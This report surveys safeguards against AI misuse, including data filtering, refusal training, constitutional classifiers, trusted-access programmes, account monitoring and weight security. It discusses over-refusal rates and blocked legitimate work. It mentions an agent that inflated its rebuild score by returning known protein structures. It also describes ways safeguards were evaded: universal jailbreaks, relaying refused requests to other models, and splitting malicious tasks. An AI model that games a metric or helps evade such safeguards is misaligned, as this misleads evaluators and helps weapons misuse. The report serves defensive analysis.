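In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues report a filter that resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, while Maiwald and colleagues report one that someone could reverse for about $80. Much of the conflict disappears when the attacks are compared in dollars or computing operations. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. By a rough rule of thumb, that attack needed about 13 billion billion operations, and restoring the largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' study took 14 to 24 billion billion. The studies also used different standards, since O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with other safeguards, most of which fail almost at once, and Maiwald and colleagues considered what an attacker could afford.

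The two kinds of model may also differ in real ways, though no experiment has isolated these differences. The most important is probably the supply of data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, and the $80 does not include the cost of finding them. Text that teaches someone to make a weapon is harder to collect, and an attacker would need some expertise to recognise good material. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset they used for fine-tuning and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. They do not know how good an attacker's data would have to be, so this figure is a reason to expect difficulty, not a measure of what an attacker would spend.

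The tests may also matter, because fine-tuning a protein model on viral proteins gives it direct practice at one of the tasks the researchers then tested. A language model has to learn facts from documents and apply them to questions in a different form, which is plausibly slower. Related viruses also share much of their structure, so a biological model can fill some gaps from what it has already learned, whereas an isolated fact about a laboratory method may have nothing similar in the remaining text.

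If lack of data is the real obstacle, restricting access to it would keep filtering effective for longer. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. When they removed only some virus families, the models mostly got worse at those families alone, which suggests that they could not generalize to them from the others. The Evo 2 results suggest that withholding data on a single species would achieve little unless the restriction also covered its close relatives. Restricting access would also not affect sequences that people have already downloaded.

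### A partial cut in hacking skill

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied filtering to Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, but kept general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

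Moonshot measured the effect of cutting its model's hacking skills on a test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 percent, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

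It did achieve Moonshot's stated aim, at least on this test. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7 percent, which the version without the cuts would have exceeded and the released version did not. But if each company only has to stay behind the leading open model, the standard weakens whenever somebody releases a stronger one.

A cut of this size does not keep serious hacking ability away from attackers. K3 was already a concern at 33 percent. TechInformed reported that UK and US government agencies found it "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it and gave it initial network access. A model that solves 81 percent of such tasks fails about twice as often as one that solves 90.5 percent, which may slow an attacker down. But an attacker can often try again or choose another target.

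The small effect probably has two causes. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one, so a company that wants to sell a good coding model cannot remove those skills. The filtering may also have come too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. If the company filtered only the added training, which seems likely, the model would have kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. By contrast, the models in *Deep Ignorance* never saw the removed documents.

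### The dispute over cost

In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data and trained new models on the rest. The results were encouraging but limited. Filtering cut by a third the margin by which the model beat random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge, with no loss of useful abilities.

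An Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse later explained why the company decided not to rely on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about weapons had made fairly little difference. Removing more would probably have taken out so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers classifiers because it can update them when someone discovers a new attack, whereas changing a filter means retraining the model. The employee did not rule out filtering material with few legitimate uses, such as papers on how developers monitor and control AI systems.

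One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, speaking personally, replied that Anthropic had not published the evidence others would need to judge this. It had not said how much useful biology the models lost, how careful the filter was, or whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, a step that had prevented most of the damage in *Deep Ignorance*. It was also unclear whether the company had run all the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

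The public evidence gives some support to both. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on general biology questions, but a model can pass a textbook test and still be of little help to a working virologist. In the protein study, filtering spared the model's performance on other proteins but worsened it on viral ones, which a vaccine designer may need to work with. The same study suggests that a narrow filter can have much of the effect of a broad one while removing far less data. In one medium-sized model, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (about 0.1 percent of the data) had more than 60 percent of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent).

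A developer might avoid some of the drawbacks of removing dangerous knowledge by making two versions of the model. A *Deep Ignorance* researcher suggested giving most people a filtered model and giving registered biologists a second copy trained on the removed material. Maiwald and colleagues describe confining the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can delete that part from the public version. Both methods depend on the developer keeping the full version under its control.

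Anthropic's preference for classifiers makes sense for a model it runs itself, particularly since a filtered model can still use dangerous text it finds online. But it doesn't help developers of open-weight models, who often have to choose between using an imperfect filter, releasing the model with the knowledge intact, and not releasing it.

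## Refusals and classifiers that block dangerous answers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check each request before the model answers, and each answer as the model writes it. Developers also train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. These measures all have limits, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says no AI system on the market has perfect defences against them.

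### One request, four stages

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical that could go into a weapon. An input classifier estimates the probability that the request is dangerous. If the estimate is above the developer's cut-off, the system blocks the request before the main model answers. Running a second model on everything the user sends takes some computing, and it delays the start of the answer if the system waits for the result. The classifier also blocks some people with good reasons for asking, because it judges only the text, and a chemical-safety inspector might ask much the same question as a criminal.

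If the request passes, it goes to the main model, which may refuse it. Developers train this behaviour after pretraining by showing the model examples of dangerous requests with suitable replies. They also have people or other models score its replies so that further training favours the better ones, as Clifford explains in *Preventing AI Misuse*. A trained refusal adds almost no delay or computation, since the model would have had to write a reply anyway. However, the model may also refuse harmless requests that resemble the dangerous examples. Better training can reduce both unsafe replies and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

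Training alone has a poor record of stopping determined users. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023 and reduced rule-breaking responses by 82 percent, but Clifford notes that someone jailbroke the model within 24 hours.

If the model starts to answer, an output classifier reads the answer as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that estimates, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Once the estimate passes the cut-off, the system stops the answer, even in the middle of a sentence. The delay is small because users don't have to wait for a check of the whole answer. The added computation is a bigger burden, because the classifier has to run on every token of every answer, and a mistake can cut off a harmless answer that the user was already reading. Errors in the surrounding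 software can also weaken the safeguard. In one of Anthropic's tests, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Finally, the system logs the conversation so the company can look for misuse later. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic decides which conversations deserve attention. After each response, the system prompts the model to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether the model refused, and how urgently a person should review the case. This takes little computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

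On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms. That may be tolerable if flagged conversations are only queued for review, but refusing to answer them would annoy a lot of people. The figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count any misuse that both missed. Anthropic says the method has found large-scale misuse that its other methods missed.

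Logging adds no delay for the user, but it takes up reviewers' time and reduces the user's privacy. It also comes too late to withdraw an answer, though the company can use what it learns to close an account or improve its classifiers.

### Building a classifier from written rules

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. In Sharma and colleagues' example for chemical weapons, the allowed topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. A classifier trained without the allowed list would learn to block too much chemistry.

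A language model without refusal training then writes requests that cover all the categories, together with harmless and harmful answers. The developers translate and rephrase these examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They add ordinary harmless requests written by contractors, and fine-tune a language model on the labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones.

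Training an output classifier is harder because each label describes a complete answer, while the classifier has to judge an unfinished one. For example, two answers might begin with the same harmless paragraph of chemistry before one turns to making a weapon. If every token counts equally in training, the best prediction during the shared paragraph is a 50 percent chance of harm, although nothing in it is dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to the 2025 work, describes a way to avoid this problem for one kind of classifier. The method averages the classifier's score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't trigger a block, and then weights each point in the answer in proportion to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. Points with a low score barely count, so the classifier can treat the opening as harmless and still learn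 to react when the answer becomes dangerous.

The developer also has to choose the cut-off, with the same trade-off as in data filtering. Sharma and colleagues chose the cut-offs that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms within fixed limits. For example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate on a public collection of longer chatbot conversations.

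To cover a new danger, the developer adds a rule, generates new examples and retrains only the classifier. But somebody has to think of the danger first, because the classifier gets no examples of a category that the rules leave out.

### Attacks blocked, refusals added, computing spent

Paid red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on Anthropic's first prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot.

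The improved version in the same paper covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86 percent of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model when it had only its trained refusals, compared with 4.4 percent when the classifiers were added. The classifiers increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

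The refusal figure amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, too few to distinguish from chance. It also depends on how much the rules cover. Sharma and colleagues put the false-positive rate at about 1.74 percent with rules that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones. The 4.4 percent is probably optimistic too, because the test used a fixed set of attacks, while people adapt their attacks to the defence. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the system in February 2025, one entrant found a universal jailbreak within the week.

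Part of the weakness came from judging requests and answers separately, since an answer can look harmless until someone reads it beside the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the two together. It was more robust but used 50 percent more compute than the earlier pair. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it. When this first classifier flags an exchange, the system sends it to the exchange classifier instead of refusing, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't by itself block a harmless answer.

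In the final version, a probe does this first check by turning the main model's internal activity into a score. This adds almost no computation because the main model has already produced that activity. In a month of traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the full classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

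| System | Added computing (first generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

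The saving in computing is large. If the first generation increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent, 3.5 percent of that increase is about 0.8 percent, which is close to Anthropic's own figure of roughly 1 percent.

The final system's refusal rate was 0.05 percent, about a third lower than a first-generation system's. Cunningham and colleagues measured that earlier system again for the comparison in the table and found a rate of 0.073 percent. Anthropic describes the final rate as an 87 percent drop, but that is relative to the 0.38 percent measured in 2025. The two middle designs refused fewer requests than the final one.

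The gain in robustness is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Red-teamers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They would have found between three and four at the first generation's rate, and about two at the rate of the design just before the final one. A single discovery is decent evidence of progress since 2025 but little evidence about whether the probe made the system harder to break.

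### Why shared weaknesses matter more than the number of layers

The International AI Safety Report compares layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese: an attack gets through only if the holes line up. Suppose, for illustration, that an input classifier, a trained refusal and an output classifier each miss 10 percent of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1 percent of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

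Now suppose that 5 percent of attacks use a technique that defeats all three layers. Each layer still misses 10 percent of attacks overall, but about 5 percent now get through all three, fifty times as many as if the layers failed independently. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely change that figure, but fixing the weakness in one of the three would cut it to a small fraction of a percent. A developer with money for one more safeguard should therefore look for one that fails on different attacks, even if it is weaker on average.

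Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of the attacks on their first prototype. About 16 percent of these attacks worked on a model with no safety training. The rest failed mostly because the red-teamers had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer useful. Trained refusals reduced the success rate to 14 percent, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The classifiers accounted for most of the reduction, but they also refused 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

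Some evidence suggests that different kinds of classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming. Two separate classifiers' scores agreed more with each other than the probe's scores did with a separate classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This makes sense because the probe uses the main model's internal activity, while the others work from the text. But all of them learn from examples based on the same rules, so a gap in the rules could weaken each one. Self-assessment may have a similar problem, since an attack that misleads a model into answering might also mislead it when it assesses the conversation.

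Developers worry so much about universal jailbreaks because a beginner would need good help with most of the steps towards a weapon, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly every question. Without one, getting all the answers could be much harder. If a project required ten detailed answers and an attacker had a 60 percent chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that imperfect classifiers could greatly reduce uplift. But this calculation assumes that the attacker cannot try again and that getting one answer doesn't change the chance of getting the others, which is not true of an attacker with a universal jailbreak.

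One layer can also hide another's failure. In October 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. With the biological classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused, unlike earlier models in the same test. Versions with all their safeguards on refused every time, so the classifiers accounted for nearly all the refusals, and an ordinary user would not have noticed the model's weakness. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing each layer alone can expose such a weakness, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

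### What the leading companies used in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send requests on some sensitive topics to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than always refusing them (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). This reduces the harm from a mistake, because a student with a harmless question still gets an answer. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously. It said they would sometimes catch harmless requests but took effect in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

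That ceiling is a hundred times the 0.05 percent refusal rate of the system tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's safeguards also cover cyberattacks. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range of biological questions" sent people to the older model. In August Anthropic reduced its biology blocks by about 85 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, but it kept blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

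Anthropic also had to repair the safeguards after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. This shows how quickly a company can patch a hosted model, but blocking one known technique is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop new ones.

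According to its September system card, Claude Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described strong safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity on the version open to everyone.

OpenAI also combines trained refusals with separate classifiers, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show. In 2025, its biological safeguards began with a fast classifier that only detected whether a conversation was about biology. A second classifier, which used more compute, then checked the biology conversations. Anthropic's first check detects signs of an attack. OpenAI's approach should be harder to fool, since disguising the whole subject of a conversation is difficult, but it also sends harmless biology conversations, such as those about students' homework, to the second check. For Astra's cyber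 abilities, OpenAI described training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and using monitoring that can stop possibly unauthorised activity.

Google DeepMind and other companies strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse as a precaution in 2025. The International AI Safety Report lists deployment controls and real-time monitoring among the measures they reported.

### Why cyber requests are harder to sort

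Dangerous requests are easier to pick out in biology than in cybersecurity. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help in making a pathogen more dangerous, and written rules can name the agents and steps that matter. Blocking those requests still hinders a small number of virologists.

In cybersecurity, defenders ask the same questions as attackers. To protect its software, a company has to find the flaws first, and its staff may write a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. This is legal because the system's owner has agreed to it, but a classifier usually can't verify that consent from the request. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same program and ask it to find the flaws, and 990 of them are responsible for keeping it secure while the other ten want to attack it. A classifier that has only the text must either allow all 1,000 requests or block 990 defenders to stop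 ten attackers. A bigger classifier or more training data would not help, because the requests are identical.

Real conversations usually contain more clues, such as a target that plainly belongs to somebody else. Developers can also let users look for flaws and restrict only later steps. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic says it lets everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. This probably helps defenders more than attackers, since defenders normally have their own systems' source code and attackers often don't, although anyone can read open-source code. For riskier tasks, Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to err on the side of blocking and accepts that they will block some harmless work.

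If a company knew who was asking, it could distinguish many dangerous requests from legitimate ones that it can't tell apart by their text. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer of these blocks, and organisations doing defensive security work can apply to use it. OpenAI likewise planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first. A company can then put stricter classifiers on the public version without shutting out the defenders it has vetted.

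## Limits on access, account monitoring and the security of model weights

A company that knows who its users are can give a bank's security team help that it would refuse a stranger. It can also watch what an account does over several weeks and close it if the pattern looks dangerous. Both measures depend on the model staying on the company's servers, so the company also has to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (its trained parameters).

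### Checking who is asking

An identity check ties an account to a real person or organisation. For its cyber programme, Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations for their legal name, address and registration number (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). These checks make it harder to invent a user, and harder for a banned user to return under a new email address, but they reveal little about what the person intends.

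These checks also don't prove that the person using the account is the one who passed. Software usually connects to a model with an API key, which works like a long password. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a case in which criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier of its cyber programme.

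Most users are never checked this closely. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

### A programme for cyber defenders

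In a trusted-access programme, a developer loosens some safeguards for users it has vetted. Anthropic's cyber programme has three tiers.

| Tier | Who can join | What it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, with up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing working attacks | Two weeks |
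| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users | Tests of those systems and research into the most severe techniques | None, because Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

A classifier usually can't verify that the owner of a system has consented to a test. Anthropic therefore asks an in-house team that wants Red Team Access to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team must also offer evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. This is a better check than reading the request, but Anthropic still relies on the team's word that the owner approved a particular test, and on applicants' statements that they have controls such as background checks.

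An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives reasons for turning organisations away. The company is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it considers the risk that someone could force a member to hand over its access.

Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage at every tier. It normally stores members' conversations to look for misuse, and by default it requires human review of automated safety flags. Organisations already exempt from data storage can keep that exemption when they join, which leaves investigators less to examine later.

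### A programme for biologists

OpenAI goes further for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-sciences research. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. Vetting customers is the primary safeguard for this model, which OpenAI runs without the automated monitors that block dangerous answers in real time on its main models.

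To qualify, an organisation needs a legitimate research mission, a credible use for the model, oversight of its own research and secure control over who can log in. OpenAI also verifies non-government applicants as businesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* now describes two tiers. The Discovery tier, which has stricter monitoring, covers everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier gives approved organisations the stronger models, including GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate plan.

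After approving a customer, OpenAI looks for misuse using classifiers and signals about the account or organisation, and specialists review some risky activity where possible. OpenAI can then narrow or revoke access. But without real-time blocking, a dishonest employee of an approved laboratory could get an answer before anyone reviewed the conversation. OpenAI therefore requires customers to give access only to staff who need it and to guard against misuse by insiders. In a separate programme for its main models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

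The Rosalind system card reports six tests of the model's potentially dangerous biological skills but no tests of how OpenAI vets applicants for access. Red-teamers can attack a classifier thousands of times and count their successes. A comparable test of vetting would be to submit fake applications and count how many OpenAI approved.

Anthropic also has a life-sciences programme. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* says approved professionals will get Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research. By September 2026, Anthropic had enrolled only its first participants, in partnership with the US government.

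### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release means giving a model to a small group first and widening access later. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to qualified US companies in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Mythos 5.1 was also released first to a set of US organisations.

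A limited release gives people time to find faults while few users can exploit them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a check of that model's biology safeguards during such a release. If the check finds serious problems, the company can also withdraw a hosted model. But the early users are mostly people the developer trusts, so a first month without incidents is weak evidence about what attackers will do once they have access.

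### Watching the whole account

A classifier that checks one message at a time can miss a harmful project spread over many messages. Anthropic describes an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small requests. In another case, a Russian buyer sought goods for customers that were probably in the government and defence industry. Each price request and tender document looked ordinary on its own.

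Account monitoring lets investigators connect a user's separate requests, such as one for a web page on Monday and one for a fake login box on Thursday. They can also use information that isn't in the text, such as a connection shared with banned accounts or tens of thousands of messages in a few days. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They then ban the accounts involved.

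Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out those with too little detail to analyse. But an account's history may mix the work of unrelated people, because resellers put many customers behind one account. It may also be incomplete, because some users divide their work between several companies' models and no single company sees all of it.

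Privacy also limits monitoring, because investigators can't read conversations that weren't stored. Anthropic is introducing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. That could expose a rogue employee, but it seems much weaker when the customer's management is involved in the misuse.

### Ninety-five real alarms among 100,000

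Dangerous conversations are so rare that even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. If a company handles 100 million conversations and 100 of them are dangerous, a monitor that catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others will flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the company banned every flagged user, it would ban roughly a thousand innocent people for each dangerous one.

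Raising the detection rate to 99 percent would catch four more dangerous conversations. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would remove about 90,000 false alarms, which would matter much more to the staff who handle them.

Companies can handle the problem with second-stage review, in which a flag leads to a closer look instead of an automatic ban. Suppose a slower and more accurate classifier reads the flagged conversations and keeps 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. About 86 dangerous and 1,000 harmless conversations remain. If specialists spend 15 minutes on each, they need about 270 hours. The second stage also misses nine or ten dangerous conversations that the first monitor had caught.

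The 1 percent is probably optimistic, because the harmless conversations that reach this stage already looked dangerous once, and a classifier reading the same text may repeat the mistake. Account history helps because it adds new information. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 10 million accounts with ten conversations each, and all 100 dangerous conversations belong to ten accounts. If reviewers open only accounts with at least three flags, they will almost certainly find all ten dangerous accounts. If false alarms were random, they would also open about one harmless account.

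In practice, false alarms are concentrated in certain accounts. A virologist may set off the same alarm every working day, so a person still has to check whether the account belongs to a vaccine laboratory. An attacker who has only one dangerous conversation would also not trigger a three-flag rule, so companies still need to review the most serious single alarms.

### Five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of people using Claude for biology that could support weapons development. Anthropic knew of no private company that had published such evidence before.

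The first began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military research institute alter the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Investigators then found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developer had built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and informed governments and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days.

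In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models limited the researcher to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models had helped mainly with clerical parts of data analysis and study design.

The other three cases got past the classifiers, largely because Anthropic had not designed them to block that kind of work. A reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Another researcher built a collection of venom toxins and a system for optimising them, and the stated goals included painkillers. The third redesigned toxins for a national research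 programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic says it banned the users in the two toxin cases for evading its regional restrictions.

These cases are poor evidence about intent. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote that it does "not assert that they intended harm." A vaccine researcher might do much of the same work. Someone who hides their location may be hiding a weapons programme or may just want a tool that their country can't buy. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't investigate their intent.

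Readers also can't work out from the report how many cases Anthropic missed. It explains how the company first noticed the activity in only one case, the one involving chikungunya. Anthropic chose which five cases to publish, so they are not a random sample. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That search covered one kind of user, and its completeness depends on how well Anthropic could recognise those users.

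David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the report is encouraging because Anthropic detected and disrupted the misuse. But a report on disrupted operations can only include detected ones, so it would look much the same if Anthropic had missed most of the misuse. The chikungunya operator's return also shows that a ban may interrupt a project only briefly.

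Anthropic's five cases also provide little evidence about beginners, because all of them involved trained scientists. Beginners may have stayed away, the classifiers may have stopped them early, or Anthropic may not have noticed them. Yet in a survey reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), national security experts said the chief danger was that AI would lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states.

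Anthropic concluded that trusted-access programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. The toxin cases support this, since a classifier could not have told a painkiller project from a weapons project by its text. They also show that vetting would be hard, because some of these researchers seem to have had real posts at real institutions, so checking an applicant's employer would not have been enough.

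### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Access limits only help if people can't easily get the same ability elsewhere. Some developers of specialised biological tools publish their method in a paper but keep the code and trained model private, for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers from AISI and SecureBio, tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild such tools from the papers.

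The researchers chose three tools. Two are public: ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. The third, which the researchers don't name, designs drug-like molecules, and its developer keeps the code and model closed. The agents were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Each agent got training data, 12 hours on one graphics chip and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper, with no internet access. It made three attempts at each task. The researchers scored the rebuilt tool on one measure, as a percentage of the original's result.

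On the closed tool, every agent averaged between 99 and 102 percent. On ProteinMPNN with the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5 percent, and Kimi K3's best attempt reached 97.7 percent. Attempts cost an average of about $13 for the closed tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100 percent, but by returning known protein structures instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60 percent at best, and almost all of its structures lacked the flat sheets common in natural proteins. The time limit may explain some of the failure, because the original training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours.

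The high scores overstate how much of each tool the agents recovered. For the closed tool, the score was the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, which need not be useful drugs or dangerous poisons. The agents may also have remembered some of the public code from training. An automated check found possible signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but only 3 of 24 at the closed tool.

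Even so, keeping the code private looks like a weak barrier for simpler tools, and a developer can't count on the difficulty of programming to keep a dangerous tool out of reach. Publishing less about the method may not help much either. The average ProteinMPNN score was 84.5 percent with only the abstract and 92.2 percent with the full paper, and the closed tool's score barely changed.

Limits on the coding agents would help only partly. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried Claude Fable 5, which refused the task, but Kimi K3, which anyone can download, did nearly as well as the original ProteinMPNN.

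The researchers gave the agents the training data, so the experiment didn't test whether agents could get that data themselves, which may be the most important barrier. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that training AlphaFold 2, a well-known tool for predicting protein structures, could now cost as little as $50,000. They estimate that the data behind it, built up over decades, cost about $12 billion. They recommend customer checks for powerful biological tools that could be misused, and controls on new datasets about dangerous viruses. When agents can rebuild a tool in an afternoon, controls on data are likely to remain effective for longer than customer checks.

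### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it on their own computers, where it is as exposed as an open-weight model. The developer can no longer apply its classifiers, see the conversations or cut off access by closing an account. Only data filtering still offers some protection, and the developer can't undo the theft.

Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so states and well-funded criminal groups are the most likely to steal its weights. But if one of them published the weights, anyone with enough computing power could use them.

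A large model's weights take a long time to copy if the company limits the rate of outgoing data. At 10 megabytes a second, copying a terabyte takes about 28 hours, which gives security staff time to notice. Other defences include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and keeping the number of people with access small.

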